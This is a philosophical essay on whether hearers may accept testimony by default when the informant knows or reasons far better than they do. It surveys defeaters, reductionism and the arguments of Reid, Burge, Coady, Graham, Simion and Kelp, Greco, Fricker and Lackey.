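# Default acceptance of testimony when the informant is more capable than the hearer

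## What are default acceptance and epistemic asymmetry?

The epistemology of testimony studies the beliefs people take from others. Testimony here means any statement, spoken or written, that someone takes as a source of belief, and much of what anyone believes about history, science, politics or the neighbours comes from it. Default acceptance is the idea that a hearer may believe what a speaker says without first collecting evidence that the speaker is reliable, as long as the hearer has no reason to think otherwise. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, mostly with ordinary conversation in mind, such as exchanges about directions, sports scores or the time. The idea is harder to defend when the speaker knows or reasons much better than the hearer, because the hearer may have no way of noticing an error or a lie.

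Nick Leonard's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with two cases. In the first, a friend tells a fan that the fan's favourite team won last night. The fan knows that the friend is a highly reliable sports reporter, has no reason to doubt her this time, and believes her. In the second, the fan hears the same news from a stranger. The fan has no idea whether the stranger often speaks the truth, but has no good reason for doubt and again believes the news. Leonard considers the first belief clearly justified, but says only that it is "a lot less clear" whether the second is.

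A belief is "justified", in the technical sense used here, when it has some strong connection to the truth, through evidence, reasons or a dependable way of forming beliefs. A justified belief can still be false, and a true belief can lack justification, as when the fan's only reason for believing in the victory is that he wore his lucky scarf. New information can also remove justification, and the debate about default acceptance depends on how that happens.

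### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens justification. The philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds, which Graham and Lyons summarize in *The Structure of Defeat*. A rebutting defeater for the belief that *p* is a reason to believe that *p* is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to believe that one's reasons for *p* are inadequate.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives a standard example of each. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there, which rebuts her belief that she sees one. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, but the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. This undercuts the visitor's belief that the widgets are red, because it removes his reason for the belief without suggesting that they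 are some other colour.

Both kinds of defeater can apply to the stranger's testimony. If the fan reads in a newspaper that the team lost, he has a rebutting defeater. If he learns that the stranger names winners at random to amuse himself, he has an undercutting defeater, which removes the support the stranger's word gave him but gives him no reason to think the team lost. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the newspaper turns out to be last year's, the stranger's word counts again, which is why the principles below refer to "undefeated" defeaters.

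A lie is not by itself a defeater in this sense, so a fan taken in by a skilled liar may be justified throughout. Some philosophers also apply the word to facts the believer is unaware of, but such facts stop a belief from being knowledge without affecting its justification. Whether justification is defeated depends on the evidence on the hearer's side, though philosophers disagree about how to describe it. Leonard's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follow Jennifer Lackey in separating psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer actually has, from normative ones, which are doubts the hearer ought to have given the evidence. Graham and Lyons reject this split. On their view a groundless doubt defeats nothing, and when a hearer ignores good evidence of unreliability, the evidence itself is the defeater. They also point out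 that other writers use "normative defeater" for evidence the hearer never had but should have found, such as a letter under the doormat. This third usage requires the most of a hearer, and it is harder to say how much a hearer should investigate when the speaker is far better informed.

### Positive Reasons and Presumptive Right

Leonard sums up the two main positions in a pair of principles.

- Positive Reasons: a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if (a) the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, which do not in the end rest on testimony, and (b) the hearer has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.
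- Presumptive Right: a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if the hearer has no such undefeated defeater.

Reductionists hold Positive Reasons and non-reductionists hold Presumptive Right. Both accept clause (b), so they disagree only about clause (a). The friend satisfies both principles. The stranger satisfies only Presumptive Right, unless the fan can find a reason in the situation to believe him. The right that non-reductionists affirm is often called default entitlement. Some of them also want the hearer to stay alert to signs that a speaker is insincere or mistaken, which is called monitoring in this literature.

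According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, David Hume in 1748 and Thomas Reid in 1764 gave the earliest clear statements of the two positions, and the labels come from a 1973 paper by C. A. J. Coady. Hume wrote that our assurance in testimony comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". On this view, the hearer reasons, at least implicitly, that *p* is true because a speaker says so and such speakers have usually been right about such things. The view is called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. Reid held that nature disposes people both to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, so trust comes before any record of success. Few philosophers today defend Hume's account in its full form.

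Reductionists disagree about what the hearer's positive reasons must support. Suppose a friend says that he has got a puppy. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is a reliable way to form beliefs, while local reductionists require reasons to think that this friend is reliable about this sort of thing on this occasion.

To meet the global demand, a hearer may need Bill's word to confirm what Alice says and Carly's word to confirm Bill's, and this chain either returns to Alice or never ends. As Coady argued, no single person has observed enough of history, medicine or biology to confirm that what people say about these subjects is generally reliable.

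The local demand avoids that problem, since one can visit the friend and see the puppy, but it seems too strict in other cases. A traveller who has just arrived in a new country asks a stranger on the street where her hotel is and is told it is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing this, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger or how honestly people there answer such questions. Tim Kenyon has replied on the local reductionist's behalf that she can learn more from the setting than it seems. Three-year-olds raise the same difficulty, because they have not lived long enough to check their parents' record. The usual objection to Presumptive Right is that it permits gullibility, since it appears to allow a hearer to believe an anonymous blogger merely because she has no reason to doubt him.

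Some positions fall in between. Lackey requires the hearer to have some positive reasons for accepting the testimony, though weaker ones than reductionists want, and also requires the speaker to actually be reliable.

Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, imagines a customer in a coffee shop who overhears one student telling another that the Jaguars came back in the fourth quarter to beat the Titans. The customer already knows that the teams were due to play, that they were evenly matched, and that friends seldom lie to each other about football. Non-reductionists don't deny that this background adds support. They claim only that the assertion supplies some defeasible justification on its own. Smith thinks even this is too strong, because a customer who reaches the belief through a botched inference is not justified, whatever the student said. His objection doesn't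 affect clause (a), however, since he requires the belief to be properly formed but doesn't require further reasons for it.

### Why "accepted unless shown false" is too loose

People often shorten non-reductionism to a slogan. Jonathan Adler's earlier version (2006) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes Leslie Stevenson's summary of Reid, "any assertion is creditworthy until shown otherwise". A quick reader can take this to mean "accepted unless shown false", which is a more permissive rule than Presumptive Right.

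The slogan and Presumptive Right differ in the case of the stranger who names winners at random. His statement that the team won may be true, and under the slogan it would stand until someone produced the real score. Under Presumptive Right, the fan loses his justification as soon as he learns that the stranger picks at random. Leonard's wording makes this slightly less clear, because it speaks of defeaters indicating that the testimony is "false or unlikely to be true", and a random report makes its content no less likely than it was before. But his notes give the belief that a speaker is unreliable as a central example of a defeater, so undercutting defeaters clearly count.

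Under Adler's own default rule, it is correct for a hearer, H, to accept an assertion in normal conditions "unless H has special reasons to object". His exceptions include reasons to doubt the source or setting and reasons to doubt the claim itself. Jurors do not simply believe witnesses, and nobody simply believes advertisers, whose main aim is to persuade, even when no particular statement has been shown to be false. When a stranger says that the nearest filling station is more than three hours away, the hearer doubts the claim itself. Adler also records a worry that rules of this form are empty unless there is some limit on what counts as a special reason, since one could explain any refusal to believe by finding a special reason afterwards.

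When a speaker is far more capable than the hearer, the hearer can rarely show that a claim is false, so the only evidence she ever gets against it may be evidence about the speaker.

### Four asymmetries and a conflict of interest

"Epistemic asymmetry" means a large difference between speaker and hearer, and it covers at least four things that an everyday case can contain separately.

The most common epistemic asymmetry is a difference in access, where the speaker has seen something the hearer has not. For example, a friend outside a taco truck phones to say there is a long queue. She knows this because she is there, and she need not be cleverer or more careful than the person she is phoning.

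A speaker may also be right more often than the hearer, even when both are looking at the same thing. Leonard imagines two people who each identify a plant as Pacific poison oak: a local resident who knows a little about plants, and a botanist with a doctorate who studies this species. Leonard says a hearer can learn from either, but a belief based on the botanist's word seems epistemically better.

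In other cases, the hearer cannot follow the informant's reasons. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true. The friend could read the proof line by line and still not see why any step holds, so he could not tell a gap from a sound step.

Finally, the hearer may be unable to check whether the claim is true without relying on the informant who made it. For example, a widow reports what her husband said to her just before he died, with nobody else in the room. Her claim is easy to understand, but nobody else can confirm it.

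An informant can have some of these advantages without the others. A weather forecaster is right more often than her listeners and has reasons few of them could follow, but anyone can check her forecast by looking out of the window the next day. The widow has no special skill, and nobody will ever check what she says. The advantages also affect trust in opposite ways. Greater reliability is a reason to believe the speaker, while reasons the hearer cannot follow and claims she cannot check leave her unable to find out when the speaker is wrong. A surgeon, for example, can be superior in all four respects, and then the hearer has more reason for trust and less protection if it is misplaced.

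Epistemic asymmetry is different from a conflict of interest, which depends on what the speaker gains from being believed. In a case from Sanford Goldberg, retold by Leonard, Fred tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred made this up because he has something to gain if she believes it, and by luck it is true. He deceives Wilma even though he knows no more than she does about where Barney was. The forecaster knows far more than her audience but usually has nothing to gain by misleading them. Adler says that one ordinary reason to trust people is that they rarely have a good motive to lie. An asymmetry does not give a speaker such a motive, though it makes a lie harder to catch.

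### Experts and the core cases

Most arguments about default acceptance have concerned rough equals, as Adler's version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, last revised in 2012, makes explicit. Adler asks why a hearer should take the bare word of someone who could lie or be mistaken. To isolate that question, he defines a class of core cases in which one speaker utters one sentence in order to inform; the hearer knows nothing special about the speaker; no profession or institution requires accuracy; and the speaker has no special "expert knowledge" of the topic. His examples are the time, the weather, driving directions, sports scores and the whereabouts of acquaintances.

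This makes methodological sense, since an expert's credentials would bring in grounds for belief beyond the speaker's word. It does not remove every asymmetry, because someone asking for directions lacks the local's knowledge, and Adler says that hearers typically cannot check a speaker's reliability or sincerity during the exchange. But the traveller who walks three blocks soon finds out whether the hotel is there. The core cases leave out speakers whose reasoning the hearer cannot follow, and they include few claims whose truth or falsity never becomes known. A literature on experts goes back at least to John Hardwig's work in the 1980s, but it mostly developed separately from the dispute between reductionists and non-reductionists. Leonard's current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still treats expert testimony as a separate question, in its own section.

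Adler later lifts the restriction. After listing background evidence that supports trust in the core cases, he observes that people are just as willing to accept claims well beyond them, such as that DNA is a double helix. Some of that evidence applies less easily to such claims. The list includes the points that testimony must be largely true because people act on it and would notice if it failed, and that hearers filter out what is implausible. Both depend on what the hearer can notice. Anyone who knows roughly what Florida is like in summer would reject a report of a snowstorm in Miami Beach last July, but a person who has never studied genetics has very little basis for rejecting a false statement about DNA. For science, Adler relies more on reputation, replication and peer review, which can work even when the hearer understands nothing, because the speaker's competitors do the checking.

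## Do the arguments for default trust survive a large gap in ability?

If a hearer may believe people without evidence that they are reliable, something other than her evidence has to explain why believing them usually leads to the truth. People can lie, and they often have something to gain by it. Simion and Kelp (2020), in *How to Be an Anti-Reductionist*, call this the source problem and divide it in two. The subjective problem is whether a hearer who takes people at their word is gullible. The objective problem is whether speakers tell the truth often enough for their word to be a good source of belief. A hearer who does all she can to catch liars, but is bad at it, isn't gullible, but she may still form many false beliefs.

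Each of the main arguments for default acceptance rests on a claim about speakers: that they are naturally truthful, that they are rational, that others can interpret their language, that norms restrain them, or that they are on the hearer's side. Any of these claims could be true of a stranger giving directions but false of a speaker who knows or reasons far better than the hearer.

### Reid's natural dispositions

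Reid's argument depends on an analogy with perception. People trust their eyes without first proving that eyesight is reliable, and Reid thought that whatever gives them the right to do so also gives them the right to trust testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three dispositions behind this view: people naturally tend to tell the truth, they naturally tend to believe what they hear, and they have some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

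The tendency to believe belongs to the hearer, so it doesn't depend on how capable the speaker is. Graham's *What's Wrong With Testimony?* cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and others which suggest that people are strongly disposed to believe an assertion once they understand it, but can hold back if they have a reason to doubt it or enough attention and motivation. Graham adds that a strong pull towards a belief does not justify it, since delusions and hallucinations have the same pull. Reid's argument therefore depends on speakers in fact tending to tell the truth.

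Reid's argument applies to human experts and is somewhat stronger for them. If human beings are naturally truthful, so are surgeons and physicists, and experts are also more likely to be right when they say what they believe. But the argument gives no support to trusting a speaker who doesn't share human nature, and its analogy with perception has a weakness that gets worse when the speaker is more capable than the hearer.

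In *Conspiracies and Lyes*, Faulkner (1998) illustrates that weak point with an invented newspaper story. Elizabeth Taylor shouts "Car!" and her chauffeur swerves to avoid a collision. Her shout alerted him as surely as if he had seen the car himself. But if Taylor had merely wanted him to slow down, she might have shouted "Car!" on an empty road, which would have been sensible. Faulkner calls speakers "artful" when they don't believe what they intend to communicate. Eyes can malfunction, but they have no purposes that a false image would serve. A more capable speaker has more ways to be artful, because he can better predict how the hearer will act on a given statement.

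Reid's third disposition is supposed to protect the hearer from such speakers, and a large gap weakens it most. Developmental psychologists, including Paul Harris, Melissa Koenig and Kathleen Corriveau, have studied how young children accept testimony, including whether they favour people who have been right before. Even a child who does so needs some independent knowledge. If one adult calls a ball a ball and another calls it a shoe, a child who already knows the word "ball" can work out whom to ask about an unfamiliar object. A child who knows neither word learns only that at least one of the adults is wrong. An adult listening to two geneticists disagree may be in the same position.

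### Burge and the rational source

Tyler Burge tried to show that trust in testimony has a basis in the nature of reason that doesn't depend on what human beings are like. His 1993 paper "Content Preservation" defends the Acceptance Principle, a version of Presumptive Right that covers any proposition that someone presents as true and the hearer understands. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) reconstructs the argument for this principle as follows.

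1. An intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes a system of beliefs and intentions that responds to reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being has perception, memory and reasoning that give it mostly true beliefs and let it correct its errors.
3. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth.

Both signs can mislead, so the entitlement is defeasible. Since neither premise relies on observations of how honest people are, Burge regards the conclusion as a priori. It also applies to any rational source, whether that is, in Graham's words, "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob". Of all the arguments for default acceptance, this one extends most directly to a speaker far more capable than the hearer. The extension looks sound with respect to competence. A better reasoner should have more true beliefs, and Burge adds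 that a rational person would not make assertions about matters on which she isn't competent.

The difficulty is sincerity, because a rational being may have many true beliefs and still have no reason to share them. Graham admits that for a long time he couldn't see why Burge thought otherwise. Burge answers that reason serves the individual's practical ends but also has the function of presenting the truth "independently of special personal interests". He accepts that a lie can be rational, all things considered, when it serves the liar's interests. But the liar then sets one function of reason against the other, and in that respect is not fully rational. A hearer with no reason to suspect special interests may therefore assume that the speaker has none. Someone who has shown rationality, Burge writes, "can be presumed to be sincere, in the absence of evidence for doubt".

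Simion and Kelp reply that even if presenting the truth is one of reason's functions, nothing guarantees that it will prevail over the practical ones. They expect the practical functions to win in exactly the cases that created the source problem, where the speaker stands to gain from a lie. Greater ability doesn't help, because a brilliant speaker is better at finding out both what is true and when a falsehood would benefit her. If her lies are never discovered, lying will benefit her more often, and the situations Burge treats as special may be quite common for her.

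Graham also objects more generally to Burge's assumption that anything with a function performs it reliably when it works normally in normal conditions. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but very few do. A rabbit's danger detector may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep rabbits alive. So reason could have the function of presenting the truth to others and perform it only some of the time. The speaker's competence isn't guaranteed either, because much of what people report comes from perception, and by 2003 Burge himself had given up the claim that perception is necessarily reliable.

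Batoon's *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door* defends a bolder reply, in the tradition of Kant's prohibition on lying, that it is never rational to assert a lie rather than the truth. If this is right, a large gap in ability supports default trust, because a more rational speaker will tell fewer lies. But the claim would have to hold even for a speaker who gets everything she wants by lying and loses nothing. On the ordinary view that rational people take effective means to their ends, such a speaker has every reason to lie.

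Burge has another defense of default trust, but it shows only that the hearer is entitled to his belief, not that the belief is true. On his account, a belief is warranted when the capacity that produced it is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions, meaning the kind that formed the capacity. For understanding speech, these include the conditions in which language evolved and in which the hearer learned to talk. Graham explains that someone who moves among habitual liars without noticing has left normal conditions but keeps his entitlement, just as an illusion doesn't make it unreasonable to trust one's eyes. Even a brain in a vat keeps it, and so does someone whom a far cleverer speaker constantly deceives, provided he has no reason for suspicion. This may answer the subjective problem, but not the objective one. A gap in ability isn't itself abnormal in Burge's sense, since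 every child learns to talk from people who know far more. It would be abnormal, though, if those people didn't care whether the child's beliefs were true.

#### When the hearer only partly understands

The Acceptance Principle also covers only what the hearer understands, and he may understand very little when the gap in ability is large. Suppose a mathematician tells a friend who knows no topology that every compact Hausdorff space is normal. The friend can tell that the sentence comes from a rational source, so Burge's first premise applies. But he can't come to believe the theorem through the principle, because he doesn't know what the theorem says. He can believe only that the sentence, whatever it means, is true.

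The hearer is worse off if he thinks he understands. He might take "normal" in its everyday sense and conclude that these spaces are ordinary. The mathematician's knowledge supports what she said, but he believes something else. Graham counts a hearer's grasp of an utterance as inaccurate when he takes the speaker to have said something she didn't. On Burge's view, an occasional misunderstanding doesn't remove entitlement, any more than an occasional illusion does. But a hearer who regularly misunderstands a subject has no reliable capacity to understand assertions about it, and entitlement depends on that capacity. So the principle can fail to cover the speaker's most advanced claims even if she is perfectly honest.

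### Coady's argument from interpretation

In his 1992 book on testimony, Coady argued that nobody could interpret a language whose speakers' reports were mostly false. An outsider learning a language from scratch can guess that a sentence means that it is raining if people say it when it is raining and seldom otherwise. If their sentences had no connection with anything going on around them, she would have no basis for giving a sentence one meaning rather than another, or even for thinking that the speakers were making reports. So if people can understand one another's reports at all, a good many of those reports must be true.

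Graham reads both Coady and Burge as holding that the assertions people understand are necessarily reliable, at least in normal conditions. He finds their arguments ineffective and says others do too. Even if Coady is right, his conclusion covers less than a hearer would need when facing an expert.

Interpretation depends more on claims about things both parties can observe, such as the weather, food and colours, than on claims about tumours or the structure of DNA. Once a patient has learned what "benign" means, she understands the sentence "your tumour is benign" equally well whether it is true or false. A doctor could tell the truth about the weather and lie about every tumour, and her patients would have no trouble interpreting her. Most of her statements might even be true, since people say far more about ordinary things than about tumours.

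A defender of Coady could reply that technical words also depend on truthful use for their meaning. If every doctor had always called malignant tumours "benign", the word would mean something different. This seems right, and it puts some limit on how wrong specialists can be as a group, but it doesn't restrict any particular specialist. A dishonest doctor can exploit the meaning that other doctors' truthful use gives to "benign". The people who notice whether doctors use the word consistently are mostly other doctors, so patients have to rely on them as well.

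Coady's argument therefore supports default acceptance of the ordinary claims on which a shared language depends. A hearer needs default acceptance least for these claims, because she can often check them herself.

### Reliable speakers and enforced norms

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but thinks it depends on facts that could have been otherwise. On the version he defends in *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, understanding a speaker as asserting something gives a hearer defeasible justification for believing it if two requirements are met. Her capacity to understand assertions must be reliable and working normally, and the assertions made in her normal conditions must be reliably true. She doesn't have to know that either requirement is met.

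He gives several reasons to expect assertions to be reliably true. Parents care about their children, and relatives about one another. People working towards a common end need their partners to be well informed. Speakers want a reputation for honesty because it brings influence and invitations to cooperate. Social norms pressure people to tell the truth. Graham also cites research by the psychologists Bella DePaulo and Timothy Levine suggesting that prolific liars are rare and that most people lie only once or twice a day, typically to smooth things over, as when someone praises a friend's disappointing stew.

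A large gap in ability affects some of these motives more than others. A mother who cares about her child has a reason to tell him which berries are poisonous even if he could never catch her lying. A mountaineer roped to a novice has a reason to tell him the truth about the anchor, because they would fall together. Both motives depend on the speaker caring what happens when the hearer acts on her word. Reputation and social pressure work only if someone discovers the lie, which is less likely when the hearer can't check. Graham leaves open whether reliability differs between kinds of assertion. Figures for everyday lying are little evidence about expert claims that no layperson could check, which might be more or less reliable than everyday talk.

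#### The ultimatum game

If people have internalised a norm of truthfulness and follow it without supervision, it matters less whether anyone would notice a breach. Graham argues that they have, partly on the basis of the ultimatum game, an economic experiment that Simion and Kelp describe. One player receives, say, €100 and proposes how to divide it with a second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. If the players cared only about money, the proposer would offer €1 and the responder would take it. But across many cultures, proposers tend to offer about €40, and responders tend to refuse much smaller amounts. Graham explains this by arguing that people have internalised norms of fair division. He thinks they have also internalised a norm of telling the truth, and so often tell it even when a lie would serve them better.

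Simion and Kelp doubt that such norms hold up when a lot is at stake. Few people would turn down a million euros because the other player was keeping 999 million. They cite a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in which proposers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose, and only one of 24 responders refused an offer at the highest stakes. But they also mention studies in which stakes of about two weeks' wages made no difference. Still, if people abandon fairness when enough is at stake, they may abandon truthfulness too, and the lies that matter most to a hearer are often those with the most at stake.

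Simion and Kelp propose that norms work by changing people's incentives. Someone who breaks a norm risks punishment, disapproval and a worse reputation, so complying is the rational default and breaking it takes an unusually strong reason. They argue that if truthfulness is the default for speakers, belief can be the default for hearers. Hearers don't need to know why speakers comply, just as a child may cross the road on a green light because drivers do in fact stop, even if he knows nothing about traffic law.

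This explanation is stronger because it doesn't require hearers to spot liars. Graham earlier held that hearers must filter out untrustworthy testimony. Simion and Kelp reply that people detect lies at rates barely above chance, so the filter would add almost nothing. In *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, Graham himself doubts that hearers must watch a speaker's demeanour. But if hearers seldom catch a lie as it happens, punishment mostly has to wait until the truth comes out. Among equals the truth often does come out, for example when the hearer finds that the shop is closed or that there is no puppy.

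#### Who enforces the norm?

In the ultimatum game, the responder knows how much money there is to divide. Suppose she didn't, and a proposer with €1,000 told her he had €100 and offered her €40. She would probably accept and think him fair. The norm of fair division would still exist, and she would still be willing to punish people who broke it, but she wouldn't know that he had. A hearer is in this position whenever a more capable speaker tells her a lie she will never discover.

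Someone other than the hearer may discover the dishonesty, however. Graham remarks that car salespeople are probably more honest than their reputation, because many American states have "lemon laws" that protect people who buy defective cars. A buyer who knows nothing about gearboxes will still notice when the car won't start, and can take the seller to court. If a surgeon recommends an unnecessary operation and the patient recovers, she may have no way of knowing that she would have been fine without it. Another surgeon could tell from her records, so the norm can still restrain the first surgeon if colleagues look at such records and are willing to report what they find.

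The argument from norms therefore depends on how the speaker compares with everyone who might check her claims, including the hearer. If she has capable rivals or inspectors, the argument can hold even when the hearer understands nothing. It fails if she is more capable than all of them, if they would rather protect her, or if the falsity of her claim would leave no evidence. The norms Simion and Kelp have in mind forbid unsupported assertions as well as lies, so undetected carelessness raises the same problem.

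One could reply that speakers rarely know for certain that they won't be caught, and that habits formed under supervision persist, as they might in a senior surgeon whose teachers once corrected her. This is reasonable for people with that kind of history, but it appeals to internalised norms again, and the results from high-stakes games count against relying on those when the temptation is large. Simion and Kelp would add that if a hearer has reason to think that the speaker's interest in lying outweighs the social penalties, she has a defeater and needs positive reasons before believing. But a hearer may easily know that an expert could deceive her undetected without knowing whether the expert has anything to gain.

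### Greco's communities

John Greco limits default acceptance to speakers and hearers who belong to the same epistemic community. Croce (2022) explains in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions* that members of such a community share practical tasks that require information, along with norms for managing it. When members bring new information into the community, their main concern is to keep errors out, so they need positive reasons to believe their sources, as a police investigator does when questioning an uncooperative witness. When members pass on information the community already has, speed matters more, and a hearer may take the speaker's word. Greco's examples include a teacher telling pupils that France is in Europe and a parent telling a small child that there is milk in the fridge.

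In these examples the speaker is much more capable than the hearer. If Greco is right about them, a gap in ability can't be what makes default acceptance inappropriate. Whether it is appropriate depends on the relationship between the two people, and Simion and Kelp suggest why. Members of a community share interests, and someone with false beliefs may act against those interests, so a speaker who lies to another member may well harm herself.

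In their counterexample to Greco, a small child tells her mother that the closure principle for knowledge holds. (Roughly, this is the principle that if you know one thing and know that another follows from it, you can know the other too.) The mother shouldn't believe this just because her child said it. But if the two belong to the same community when the mother speaks, they also do when the child speaks, so Greco's account seems to give the mother the same right to believe her child that it gives the child to believe her.

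Simion and Kelp reject an obvious repair, which is to limit default acceptance to what experts tell novices, making superior ability a reason for default trust. In another of their cases, a doctor tells her patient that his tumour is benign while blushing, sweating, babbling and looking away. She is the expert, but he shouldn't believe her. Greco could add that hearers must respond to defeaters, which would deal with the doctor case and probably the case of the child as well. But Simion and Kelp argue that he would then no longer need his division between insiders and outsiders, because being a murder suspect or a used-car salesman is itself a defeater.

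Croce reaches a similar conclusion from different cases. A stranger arrives at a poker night and says her name is Liv. The host may believe her by default, though she is an outsider bringing new information. In a hospital, a surgeon tells an oncologist that a patient won't need chemotherapy. They are colleagues, and the result of the operation is already on file, but Croce thinks the oncologist needs evidence that the surgeon is reliable about chemotherapy, which is more the oncologist's field than the surgeon's.

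These counterexamples are weaker objections to default trust in a more capable informant than they seem. In two of them the hearer is the more capable one, since the mother knows more philosophy than her child and the oncologist knows more about chemotherapy than the surgeon. The nervous doctor is more capable than her patient, but she lies badly, and her nervousness gives him a defeater. If she had stayed calm, he would have had no defeater, and the case for believing her would have depended entirely on her sharing his interests.

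It is hard to tell from community membership whether an informant shares the hearer's aims. Croce objects that Greco gives no clear way to draw a community's boundaries, so a detective and a witness may both belong to the community of their city's inhabitants, and a teacher may count as an outsider to her class. People can also share a task without wanting the same outcome. A financial adviser and her client both work on investing the client's savings, but the adviser's commission may depend on what the client believes about a particular fund.

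Even a speaker with complete goodwill may say something false. Parents tell children comforting falsehoods, and a doctor who wants to spare a frightened patient may falsely tell him that there is nothing to worry about. Among equals, a well-meaning speaker has some reason to leave the decision to the hearer, who probably knows best what is good for him. The more a speaker's judgement exceeds the hearer's, the weaker that reason looks to her, and the more tempted she is to tell him whatever will lead him to the right choice.

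### Which arguments carry over

A gap in ability mostly strengthens the case for default trust in an informant's competence. Burge's argument that rational beings tend to have true beliefs is stronger for better reasoners, though it is not a proof. Its main limit is how much the hearer can understand.

The arguments are much weaker on sincerity. Burge's fails because a speaker can become more intelligent without becoming more honest. Coady's works for ordinary claims but not for specialised ones. Reid's still applies to human experts, but the hearer loses much of the protection that Reid expected from a sense of when to distrust people. The arguments of Graham, Simion and Kelp, and Greco still apply in part, to a speaker who would suffer if the hearer were wrong or who has peers able and willing to expose her.

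A strategic informant chooses what to say for its effect on the hearer. None of the arguments for default trust gives a hearer much reason to expect the truth from such an informant when no one else can tell that a claim is false. She might be blameless for believing the informant, as Burge's account implies, but she would have to be lucky to end up with true beliefs.

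## Is having no reason to doubt enough when errors are hard to spot?

Under Presumptive Right, a hearer may believe a speaker as long as she has no undefeated reason to doubt him. Critics reply that this test is too easy to pass, because a hearer can lack reasons for doubt simply by knowing very little. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker made this objection in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She took non-reductionists to hold that a hearer may believe an arbitrary speaker without trying to assess whether what he says is likely to be true. On that view, "Someone told me so" is a complete justification. She called the view "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

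Fricker uses "gullibility" to mean a fault in how someone responds to testimony in general. A gullible hearer follows a policy that fails to screen out false testimony, in surroundings where false testimony is common enough to matter. She can be gullible even when what she believes happens to be true.

### The anonymous blogger

Fricker gives the example of a reader who believes an anonymous blogger. Patrizio (2024) develops it in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*. In March 2020, Tracy reads a post claiming that the coronavirus pandemic is a hoax that lets governments install millions of 5G stations during lockdowns. She has no other evidence about the pandemic's cause, and she believes the post. She seems gullible even though she seems to have no defeater for her belief.

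Patrizio, who defends non-reductionism, replies that the story leaves out the facts that would settle it. If Tracy knows that anonymous posts are a poor guide to world affairs, she has an undercutting defeater. If she has seen some of the evidence against the theory, she has a rebutting one. If she has noticed neither but could have found both with minimal effort, Patrizio says she has a normative defeater, in the demanding sense that covers evidence a person should have had. He compares her to a student who believes she has a class because it is Wednesday, but hasn't checked the syllabus, which lists a reading week. Tracy would have no defeater only if anonymous posts were a decent source and counterevidence was scarce, and Patrizio thinks that believing the post wouldn't be gullible in that case.

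This reply works well for the 5G theory because Tracy could find good evidence against it in minutes. Suppose instead that a virologist publishes a false claim about a viral protein, and only a few laboratories could show that it is false. Tracy wouldn't find any warning with a small effort. Patrizio could still say that she isn't gullible, since virologists are a decent source on viruses. But then the verdict depends on how reliable virologists are, and very little on her lack of doubt.

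Patrizio also argues that a good policy should produce many true beliefs as well as few false ones. Randy is so cautious that he has formed only one belief, which is true. Pete is less careful and has formed 100, of which 99 are true. Randy has the better ratio, but Pete is doing better. Someone who always waited for positive reasons would miss many ordinary truths, such as a stranger's report that her friend hasn't reached the bar yet. This is a fair point against excessive caution, but the example depends on Pete's informants being right 99 times in 100. If they were right only 60 times in 100, he would have 40 false beliefs, and it would be much less obvious that he was doing better than Randy.

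### The alien diary

Lackey's counterexample, from her 2008 book *Learning from Words*, is harder to answer by filling in details. Sam, an average adult, is walking in a forest when he sees someone drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she is from another planet, but he knows nothing about that planet or her kind. The book seems to be a diary in English. From the first page, Sam comes to believe that tigers have eaten some of the author's people while they were exploring Earth. Lackey stipulates that the book really is a diary in English, and that what it says is true and reliably written.

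Lackey thinks Sam's belief is plainly irrational. For all he knows, aliens normally deceive one another when they testify. Their language might look exactly like English but use the negation sign to affirm things. The apparent diary might be what people on Earth would call science fiction. Sam has no evidence for any of these possibilities, so he seems to have no defeater, and Presumptive Right seems to imply that he is justified.

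In Lackey's case, Sam lacks the background knowledge about aliens that a hearer has about human strangers, such as how people talk, why they lie and what they write in diaries. He still has everything else that non-reductionists usually require, including a reliable speaker and a sentence he understands.

Perrine (2014), in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, agrees that Sam doesn't know about the tigers, but argues that non-reductionists can explain why. As an adult, Sam has learned many ways testimony can go wrong. He has also learned that most of the stranger ones almost never happen with human speakers, so he may ignore them in those cases. He knows he has no such experience of aliens, so he ought to doubt whether the diary is reliable. This doubt is a defeater even though he has no evidence that this particular alien is unreliable.

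Two variations support this diagnosis. In one, Sam finds the diary and does not know that an alien wrote it. Perrine thinks Sam can learn from it, because Sam can reasonably assume the author is human. In the other, Sam is four years old and knows that an alien dropped the diary, but has not yet learned how testimony goes wrong. Perrine thinks this Sam can learn from it too.

Lackey could object that Perrine has given up non-reductionism, since he seems to require evidence that the speaker is reliable. Perrine answers that a lack of such evidence does not create the defeater by itself. The hearer must also realise that the source is radically new to him and know how testimony can fail. Perrine adds that his answer fits Burge's Acceptance Principle, under which Sam is entitled to believe the diary but loses that entitlement because of the defeater.

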